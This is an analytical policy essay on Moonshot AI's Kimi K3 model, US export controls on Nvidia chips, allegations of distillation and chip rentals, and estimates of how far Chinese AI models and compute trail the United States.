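K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, like DeepSeek's V3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its router sends each token to 16 of 896 experts. Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July and published the weights later that month. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes two main design changes. One reduces the computation needed to use earlier tokens. The other lets each layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers, where older models add them all up. Moonshot estimates that these changes, along with better data and training methods, made K3 about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2, the company's July 2025 model.

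That is a good result but not an exceptional one, since Amodei and Epoch AI put the general trend at a three- to fourfold improvement a year. Moonshot's figure may leave out some gains from post-training. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026), which reviews a talk Moonshot's head gave in March, likewise attributes K3 to months of ordinary design and training work.

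Moonshot also made the model much bigger. A common rule of thumb for training is

calculations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report, describes a model with 32 billion active parameters trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot's model card, so training it on the same amount of text would take about 9.7 × 10²⁴. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, that is about 7 million H800 hours, or 3,200 H800s running for three months, and twice as much text would require twice as many chips over the same period.

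Chinese companies had lawfully bought about 116,000 H800s before BIS blocked further sales, so a Chinese developer could in principle have done K3's main training run without any banned chips. But a frontier developer also needs compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users, and these can take more than the main run. We therefore can't tell from K3's size alone whether Moonshot needed Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips.

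Unlike DeepSeek, Moonshot didn't claim to have trained its model cheaply, and it charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, not far below American prices. Taboga (2026) compares how investors responded to the two models in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent after R1. After K3 they fell only 4.6 per cent, while shares in Zhipu, a rival Chinese developer, fell 35 per cent. Other news moved markets in both periods, but investors don't seem to have taken K3 as a sign that frontier AI needs fewer chips.

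### The chips Moonshot could use

Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, according to InfoQ (2025). Moonshot didn't name the chips it used to train K3. The K3 announcement mentions tests on H20s, which were lawful to buy for much of the period, but a company can test a model on one kind of chip and train it on another.

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a Blackwell product, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, reports that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment.

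Kratsios stated as fact that Moonshot had access to the chips, but said only that it had likely trained K3 on them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the researcher Chris McGuire omits that uncertainty, summarising the White House as stating that Moonshot trained K3 on banned chips in Thailand. It also matters whether Moonshot bought or rented the chips, because it needed a US licence to buy them anywhere but, until November 2026, could generally rent them abroad without one.

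In November Bloomberg reported on financing documents that describe a deal, signed in August, for Moonshot to rent 32 servers with Nvidia B300s in Qingyang, a city in western China. Moonshot disputes the documents, saying it has no business relationship with the servers' owner and neither took part in the financing nor approved it. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers and received no support from it. Bloomberg couldn't confirm whether anyone had obtained a US export licence, and the records no longer mentioned Moonshot after Bloomberg asked for comment, according to Stan's later article, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026).

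Even if the documents are accurate, these servers can't have trained K3, because the deal came after its release. They would also have been too few. Such servers usually hold eight chips, so the deal would cover 256 B300s. If each is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the training run estimated above would take them about 15 months. The documents are evidence about Moonshot's access to banned chips in general.

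They may also be evidence of what such access costs. The rental cost 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), a price Bloomberg put at roughly 4.5 times the going rate in the United States. A developer that paid this rate for all its compute would get less than a quarter as much for its money as an American one, so the controls can slow a company down even when it gets around them.

K3 is also hard to run without advanced chips. At 4 bits each, its parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of eight H200s, and Moonshot recommends systems of at least 64 chips. Nvidia hosts the model for developers and lists Blackwell as the supported hardware. McGuire concludes that China is becoming more reliant on American technology to keep its position. Huang concludes instead that the United States should embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it.

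Moonshot also had too few chips to serve its users. It had to suspend new subscriptions soon after the launch, and in the tests Taboga cites, K3 generated 33 tokens a second, compared with 73 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A larger or less efficient model also runs more slowly on the same hardware, so the shortage explains at most part of the difference.

### Distillation from American models

Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had distilled Fable on a large scale to build K3. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model (the teacher) many questions and trains its own model (the student) on the answers. For each answer, made up of tokens t₁, t₂ and so on, training reduces

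loss = −Σ log P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. This is the same calculation as in ordinary training on text. The difference is that the text contains worked solutions from a better model, which the developer would otherwise have to get from human experts or from costly reinforcement learning.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026). The technique is standard. American developers distil their own large models into smaller ones, and DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills into V3 from another of its own models. But the US objects to distillation without permission. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors, and Kratsios distinguished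 legitimate distillation from covert copying. China's foreign ministry replied the day after his post without addressing distillation. It attributed China's AI development to self-reliance and openness and objected to the politicising of technology, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article from the magazine Caijing.

McGuire gives two signs that Moonshot distilled from Anthropic's models. K3 often identifies itself as Claude, and its language resembles Fable's. The first is weak evidence, because the web is full of text that Claude wrote, and any model trained on it may pick up the name. A close resemblance to a recent model like Fable is harder to explain that way. Neither sign helps much in estimating how much K3 gained from any distillation.

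The amount of data is also a poor guide. McGuire describes distillation campaigns of hundreds of thousands or millions of queries. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each would come to 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1 per cent of the text Moonshot used for K2. That is too little to replace the main training run, but a small amount of the right training can improve a model a great deal. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, a far better reasoner, with about 5 per cent of the chip hours it had used to train V3.

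No one has published a reliable estimate of how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. McGuire says that it saves "a significant percentage" of the training process but not all of it, and gives no number. Taboga calls its effectiveness unresolved. Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who said that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap with US models has narrowed, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Measuring its contribution would require training the same model with and without the American data and comparing the two, which Moonshot could do but outsiders can't.

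Distillation makes the effect of the chip controls harder to judge because it partly substitutes for compute. If it were worth as much as doubling a developer's compute, it would make up for about six months' delay at Amodei's rate of progress. Chinese developers could have distilled American models even if there had been no controls, but a shortage of chips makes the compute they save more valuable. Distillation also works only after an American company has released a model worth copying, so it does more to help Chinese developers stay close behind than to put them ahead.

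### Smuggled and rented compute

Other Chinese companies have also looked abroad for chips, as Moonshot did. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used remotely. People in the data-centre business told Caijing that many Chinese companies now train models abroad and run them at home. Contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300 megawatts, though Chinese companies are not the only customers.

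ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* is the fullest public estimate of where Chinese companies get their compute. Its unit is the H100-equivalent, a chip's 8-bit speed divided by that of an H100.

| Source | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
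| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

By these figures, just over half of the compute available to Chinese companies came from chips that the United States wouldn't have let them import. The unit exaggerates that share somewhat because it counts an H20 as only 15 per cent of an H100, although the H20 is very good at inference. Chinese companies had legally bought about 1.5 million H20s.

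The figure for rented compute is the least certain because it combines known projects, such as a large ByteDance cluster in Johor, with a guess at what remains undiscovered. A post from May 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates about 670,000 H100-equivalents, a third less. ChinaTalk also doubted that Chinese companies could use distant chips for large training runs, because of communication delays. That seems wrong, since the heavy traffic in training stays inside the data centre, and Carnegie's finding suggests that companies were using distant chips this way.

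Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses one calculation based on alleged cases of chips leaving lawful channels, which gives a median of about 530,000, and another based on the number and size of sellers in China, which gives about 700,000.

Most of the uncertainty is about smuggling that nobody has detected. Indictments and press reports cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. If half of these reached China and made up a quarter of all smuggled chips, the total is 600,000; if they made up a tenth, it is 1.5 million. Epoch AI bases its central guess of about a quarter partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be very different from those for chip smuggling. Trade statistics provide some independent support. According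 to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Epoch AI's median estimate is about a third of China's total compute, the same share Feith gave the Senate. But that total excludes chips rented abroad. Adding ChinaTalk's figure for those chips lowers the share to about a fifth.

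Smuggling also grew quickly, from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, estimated that smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. Smuggling is therefore a better explanation for the Chinese models of 2026 than for V3, which DeepSeek says it trained on chips that had been legal to buy.

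### What a full cut-off would have done

If leading Chinese developers depended on chips that the controls were meant to deny them, their success reflects how much got through and doesn't show that such chips are unnecessary. Let T₂ be the date on which a Chinese developer would have reached K3's level under controls with no leaks. The effect of the controls as enforced is still T₁ − T₀, the actual date minus the date without controls, and a full cut-off would have added T₂ − T₁.

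K3 establishes that T₁ is July 2026, but the other two dates are unknown. Anyone who cites K3 as proof that controls can't work is assuming that T₂ is close to T₁.

ChinaTalk's figures allow a rough guess at what a full cut-off would have added. Without smuggled and rented chips, Chinese companies would have had about 48 per cent of their estimated compute. If methods improve fourfold a year, it would take them

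log(1 / 0.48) / log(4) ≈ 0.53 years

to make up the loss, or a little over six months. For a company that did nine tenths of its training on rented chips, the same formula gives 20 months. These estimates may be too low, because they count Chinese chips at their advertised speed, and DeepSeek reportedly found Huawei's chips very hard to train on. They may also be too high, because companies would adapt. They could move chips from inference to training, for example, and Beijing might have let more H200s into the mainland if its companies had been unable to rent abroad.

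The leak argument has its own weakness, because its supporters can attribute any Chinese success to leaks, and then nothing could count against the controls. They should have to say what evidence would change their minds. A frontier model that a Chinese company had verifiably trained on domestic chips alone would be strong evidence against the controls. DeepSeek's V4 doesn't qualify yet, because it is unclear how much of its training used Huawei's chips.

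Governments also have to judge controls by what they achieve when realistically enforced, not by the year or more that a perfect cut-off might delay Chinese developers. The United States can reduce smuggling only by finding it, often with the help of other governments, and some will always continue. Renting, by contrast, was mostly lawful. Carnegie points out that BIS could already have restricted it through the conditions on export licences but chose not to, probably because it saw no imminent threat to national security. Most of the leakage in ChinaTalk's estimate therefore came through a gap that Washington had left open, so the record up to K3 is a poor guide to what stricter but still realistic controls could do.

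Moonshot's next model, Kimi K4, may provide a better test. It is to be significantly larger than K3, and the company reportedly wants more Blackwell chips for it (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). In early November, Moonshot was reportedly looking to rent them in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Later that month, after the United States restricted such rentals, it dropped a $150 million deal for access to chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

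## How far Chinese models and computing power trail those of the United States

After Moonshot released K3, estimates of how far it trailed the best American models ranged from a couple of weeks to about six months. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research institute, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model at least four months behind and probably six. They disagree partly because they rely on different tests and partly because "behind" can mean more than one thing. Estimates of the gap in computing power are closer to each other, and in most of them the United States has between five and eight times as much as China.

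### Turning test scores into months

Models take different sets of tests, and some tests are much harder than others, so researchers first need a common scale. Many use item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who answer exam questions. CAISI (2026), the US Commerce Department's testing centre for AI, uses a simple version. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

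pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests. A model solves a task half the time if its ability equals the task's difficulty, and every 200 points of ability roughly triple its odds of success. DeepSeek's V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

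The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, works with a model's score on a whole test and gives each test a slope aⱼ as well as a difficulty:

expected score = σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A test with a steep slope separates models of similar ability well. The index can also compare models that have not all taken the same tests.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) uses models' scores and release dates to measure the lag in two ways. The backward-looking measure is how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now, which scaling01 puts at 4.4 to 5.3 months for K3. The forward-looking measure is how long Chinese models will take to become as good as the best American model is now. This requires a forecast, and scaling01 expects Chinese models to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic launched it in April 2026.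 The two measures would be equal if the lag were steady. They differ because Mythos Preview was a large step up from earlier American models and because the Chinese trend line is not catching up with the American one.

The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months understates the uncertainty, because it reflects only the time between two American releases. K3's preliminary ECI of 155.5 lies between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from March. But K3's score has a 90 per cent interval from 153.9 to 158.2. In Epoch AI's newer list of scores, American models reached the bottom of that interval in December 2025 and the top in April 2026. The lag could therefore be from just under three months to seven months.

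### Why the estimates disagree

The table adds estimates for hacking skills from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It also includes scaling01's result on a second index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

| Source | Chinese models | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best at each date, 2023 to 2025 | ECI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
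| Epoch AI | Open-weight models since January 2026, mostly Chinese | ECI | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 | Hacking tasks | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Much of the difference between estimates comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier, while CAISI found it level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI included unpublished tests, which developers cannot tune their models to. It also gave equal weight to five fields, and V4 was weak in two of them, hacking and abstract reasoning. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that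 it was running the model properly. These precautions matter because CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS and might be suspected of wanting to show that the controls work.

Models can also be ahead in one field and well behind in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 beat the best American models in tests of front-end coding, where models build web pages. But on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older. Tests of agents and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, which probably explains why K3 looks so close to the American models there. Similarly, CAISI found that K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93 to 92 per cent, but trailed it in software engineering, 56 to 63 per cent.

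Stanford University's AI Index put China's gap with the United States at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023, according to the website *US vs China*. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research company, measured a gap of 6 per cent in June, compared with an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent.

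We can't convert these percentages into months without knowing how quickly scores on the same tests rise. The percentages also depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 led V4 by 39 points on a hacking test but by only 3 points on a mathematics test, where GPT-5.5 had a perfect score. As the best model approaches 100 per cent, the gap has to shrink even if the follower stays the same number of months behind.

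Hacking tests show the opposite problem. On ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks, K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the top US models averaged 76.2, according to ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average and the best American models 28.5, as UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports. (The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so that refusals would not lower their scores.)

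These wide gaps don't necessarily mean a long lag. AISI had found GLM-5.2, a weaker Chinese model, only four to seven months behind on AISI's own hacking tests, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. But the American models it matched came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI has recorded. Such a jump widens the gap in scores at once, but the lag, measured back to when American models reached the same level, starts from zero and grows only as time passes without a Chinese equivalent. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, may explain K3's weakness at hacking. That would make sense if the public versions of American models refuse to help with attacks, because they would then provide no answers on the subject to train on.

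Test scores don't measure how much computing power a model uses to reach them. thezvi notes that K3's published scores all come from its highest effort setting, which typically uses many more tokens than Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tests. A country short of chips may therefore be able to serve far fewer people with one model than with another that has the same score.

### The lag and the dates of US measures

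For each day, Epoch AI calculates the lag as the time since the best American score was last no higher than the best Chinese score so far, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag grows by a day each day until a Chinese developer releases a model better than earlier Chinese ones, and then it drops. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

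Epoch AI doesn't date the four-month low, but two dates roughly fit. One is January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 just over four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. The other is 25 July 2025, when Alibaba released a Qwen3 reasoning model that scored 145.3. The first American model clearly above that level, OpenAI's o3, scored 146.8 and had come out 100 days earlier. That gap is closer to three months than four, so Epoch AI's calculation must differ in some detail.

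The next table shows the lag alongside the main US measures. Most entries are calculated from Epoch AI's scores and the models' release dates.

| Date | US measure | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First chip rule | A little over two years, by a rough comparison with GPT-3 |
| October 2023 | Stricter chip thresholds | At least 7 months, and growing |
| May 2024 | None | 14 months, then a sharp drop |
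| December 2024 to January 2025 | Controls on HBM; diffusion rule | 4 months, if R1 equalled o1-preview |
| April to July 2025 | Ban on the H20 | 3 months at the end of the ban |
| December 2025 | Agreement to sell the H200 | 4 or 8 months, depending on the version of the scores |
| April 2026 | None | 5 months on the ECI, 8 on CAISI's tests |
| July 2026 | None | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

The lag began to grow when GPT-4 was released in March 2023, while Chinese companies could still buy H800s. It kept growing for about seven months after the stricter rule of October 2023, then fell sharply while that rule was still in force. Chinese developers evidently managed to surpass GPT-4 without any relaxation of the controls, though they still had the chips they had bought earlier.

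The ban on the H20 looks like a more likely cause. The best Chinese score hardly moved from July to November 2025, while American models improved quickly. CAISI also found that K2 Thinking, released that November, was only modestly better than a DeepSeek model from August. By December no Chinese model had passed o3, and the lag had grown to nearly eight months.

However, this increase depends on very small differences in scores. Epoch AI later raised its score for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, from 144.6 to 146.5, within a point of o3's. That makes GPT-5, released in August, the first American model clearly ahead of it, and the lag at that date about four months. The revision is well within the margin of error, but it cuts the lag in half and removes most of the apparent effect of the ban. The H20 was also more useful for running models than for training them, so we would not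 expect its absence to affect the quality of new models so quickly.

Relaxing the rules had no visible effect either. Chinese models trailed US models by four or five months on the ECI in the first half of 2026, after Washington had agreed to H200 sales, but hardly any of those chips reached mainland China before July. No US measure was followed by a clear and lasting change in the lag. This is only weak evidence that the measures had no effect, because stockpiles delay a rule's impact and the lag might have shrunk faster without the controls.

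### The gap in computing power

Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. That is a ratio of about seven to one. If the United States also had 72 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, it had about 14 million, five times ChinaTalk's central estimate of 2.8 million for Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's full range implies a ratio between three and eight.

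Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, compares the total AI compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, and estimates how the gap would change under two US policies. In the first, the US government makes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large US cloud providers. In the second, it strictly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

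| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with Beijing | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would double the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the gap depends mostly on how many chips China can make, and so on when Chinese companies can supply enough high-bandwidth memory. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled mix of the two policies is most likely.

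A national total is a poor guide to how much computing power any one developer can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five American developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers, recommendation systems and smaller AI companies. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI therefore had about 60 per cent as much computing power as ChinaTalk estimates for all Chinese companies combined.

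The gap in the size of individual data centres, which matters mainly for training, may be even larger. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### What a shortage of compute should cost in months

Suppose American developers' training compute grows g-fold a year and Chinese developers always have one k-th as much. China then reaches today's American level after t years, when its own growth has made up the shortage:

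gᵗ = k, so t = ln k / ln g

With g = 4 and k = 6, t is 1.29 years, or about 16 months. If the two countries' compute grows at different rates, we use the American rate to calculate how long ago the United States had as much compute as China has now, and the Chinese rate to calculate how long China will need to reach the present American level.

Recent estimates of g, the factor by which compute grows each year, are close to 4. Epoch AI finds that compute for the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models since early 2025. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. The world's stock of AI chips grew more slowly, about threefold in 2025. If g is 4.5, the middle of the range for training runs, a sixfold shortage of compute equals about 14 months of growth.

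The next table applies the formula to several of Rhodium Group's ratios. The last column allows for better methods as well as more chips.

| Shortage | g = 3 | g = 4 | g = 5 | g = 4, with methods also improving fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 6 times | 20 months | 16 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 12 times | 27 months | 22 months | 19 months | 11 months |
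| 17 times | 31 months | 25 months | 21 months | 12 months |

The first three columns are much longer than the lags of four to eight months that most researchers observe. One reason is that they ignore improvements in methods. If a model's capability depends on compute multiplied by efficiency, and Chinese developers learn new methods as soon as American ones do, both factors help them reach an earlier American level:

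t = ln k / (ln g + ln e)

Here e is the yearly improvement in methods. With Amodei's guess of e = 4, capability grows as if compute were rising sixteenfold a year, so a sixfold shortage of compute puts a developer just under eight months behind. (The earlier calculations for DeepSeek and the H200 held a developer's compute fixed, so they used only the improvement in methods.) Eight months is close to the lag that CAISI measured for V4. The agreement may be partly luck, because Chinese developers don't learn every American method immediately and the ratio of all installed chips is not the ratio of compute used in training runs.

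Developers use their chips for much more than training their next model. OpenAI divided its compute about equally between research and serving users in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. K3's main run, at an estimated 3,200 H800s for three months, would have used roughly one in every 900 chips in ChinaTalk's national total. A country with a sixth of the chips can therefore still carry out a very large training run, but its developers have to run fewer experiments or serve fewer users, or fewer companies can attempt such a run.

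Chinese training runs also seem to be more than six times smaller than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that K2 Thinking took 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 16 times as many. With g = 4, a 16-fold shortage should cause a two-year lag, or a one-year lag if methods also improve fourfold each year. Yet K2 Thinking came out less than seven months after o3, the first American model clearly ahead of it. Grok 4, from the US company xAI, is a more extreme case. It may have taken 120 times as much compute as K2 Thinking, but it scored only about two points higher and came out only four months earlier. Epoch AI labels its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if they were several times too high, the formula would still predict too long a lag for K2 Thinking.

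The formula is probably more useful for estimating changes in the lag than the lag itself. If strict enforcement doubles the shortage, it adds ln 2 / ln g years to the lag, whatever the shortage was before. That is five to eight months for g between 3 and 5, or about three months if methods also improve fourfold each year. The extra delay would appear gradually, as developers finished the models they had already begun and started planning smaller ones.

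### Capital, talent and the advantages of following

Chinese companies would have had less compute than American ones without the controls too, so even a correct estimate of the delay caused by the compute shortage would not measure the controls' effect. Alibaba's planned spending on AI is less than a quarter of Microsoft's. Suppose that budgets alone would leave Chinese developers with a quarter of American compute, and that the controls account for the remaining factor of 1.5 in a sixfold gap. Dividing the eight-month delay in the table's last column in proportion to the logarithms of these two factors would attribute six months to budgets and a little under two to the controls.

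This split is only an illustration, since two companies can't represent two countries. Other figures suggest that lack of money matters even more. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

But the lack of money partly results from the lack of chips, since a company with too few chips serves fewer customers and earns less. The tripled price of H200 servers in late 2026 suggests that some Chinese buyers had money but couldn't find enough chips.

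Talent is harder to assess. In July 2024 DeepSeek's Liang thought that the best Chinese developers needed about four times as much compute as foreign ones to get the same result. If methods become four times as efficient each year, that disadvantage would put them a year behind, which is most of the 14-month lag measured in May 2024. If R1 matched o1-preview, the lag had fallen to around four months by January 2025. Chinese companies did not get much better chips in those months, so better engineering and learning from others' work are more likely reasons for the change than US export policy.

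A follower also has an easier task than a leader. OpenAI's release of o1-preview showed other developers that training models to reason at length was worth the expense. They could skip many of the experiments that had failed, and some could train their own models on the leader's answers. This helps explain how Chinese developers stay close with far smaller training runs. It also suggests that they would have trailed somewhat even without controls, because these advantages disappear once a follower catches up.

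The measured lag also depends on when American companies release their models. If they wait longer, the lag shrinks even though Chinese developers reach each level no sooner. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, and counting from that date raises scaling01's forward-looking lag from 11 months to more than 12. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models when K3 came out because the law on releasing models with dangerous capabilities was unclear, and adds that more thorough safety testing in the United States may delay releases by another month.

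The lag could also grow for reasons unrelated to chips. Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed that date, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at preventing distillation, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of the distillation crackdown, export controls and the immaturity of Chinese chips. If the lag does reach nine months, the increase alone won't show how much of it the export controls caused.

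## The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

Forecasts of a longer Chinese lag rest partly on a rule that BIS issued on 16 November 2026, effective 19 November. The rule restricts remote access, which ChinaTalk estimates is the largest single source of Chinese compute, at a little over a third of the total. Renting had been mostly lawful because of how BIS defined an export. The agency concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud did not fall under its regulations (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026).

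The measure is an interim final rule, so it applies even though BIS is collecting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still change the details.

### What data centres have to do

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a seller to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to an overseas data centre if the seller knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Hong Kong. BIS will decide applications case by case, so how much compute the rule removes depends on how many licences BIS grants.

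"Significant" means a total processing performance of more than 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. That is very few chips for training a frontier model. If Kimi K3's main run took about 7 million chip hours, as estimated earlier, it would take almost 13 months on 758 chips. With the same number, DeepSeek would have needed nearly five months for V3's main training instead of 54 days. R1's reinforcement learning used only 512 chips, so it would have fitted under the limit. The threshold restricts large training runs most and leaves room for fine-tuning and smaller experiments.

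A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of many sites. But BIS counts "linked" data centres together, and Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The company could still run separate experiments at separate sites. However, moving users' requests between sites to even out the load might make the sites linked, so splitting up the rentals is of limited use even for inference.

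The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it took no part in the original export. A data centre that was already doing so has until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS can't switch off a chip in Malaysia, but it can threaten to restrict the operator's supply of new ones. That threat is probably strong for an operator that plans to keep expanding and weak for one that only wants to earn what it can from the chips it has.

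BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what online shops and social media show their users, because it sees less danger in them. ByteDance and Alibaba both run large recommender systems. The exemption may be hard to enforce, since a company can use the same chips to train a language model.

The rule also covers indirect access, and BIS expects data centres and chip sellers to investigate who owns their customers. The New York Times reported that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to The Business Times. Under the rule, such an arrangement needs a licence if it exceeds the limit and the supplier knows about it.

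### Five more countries

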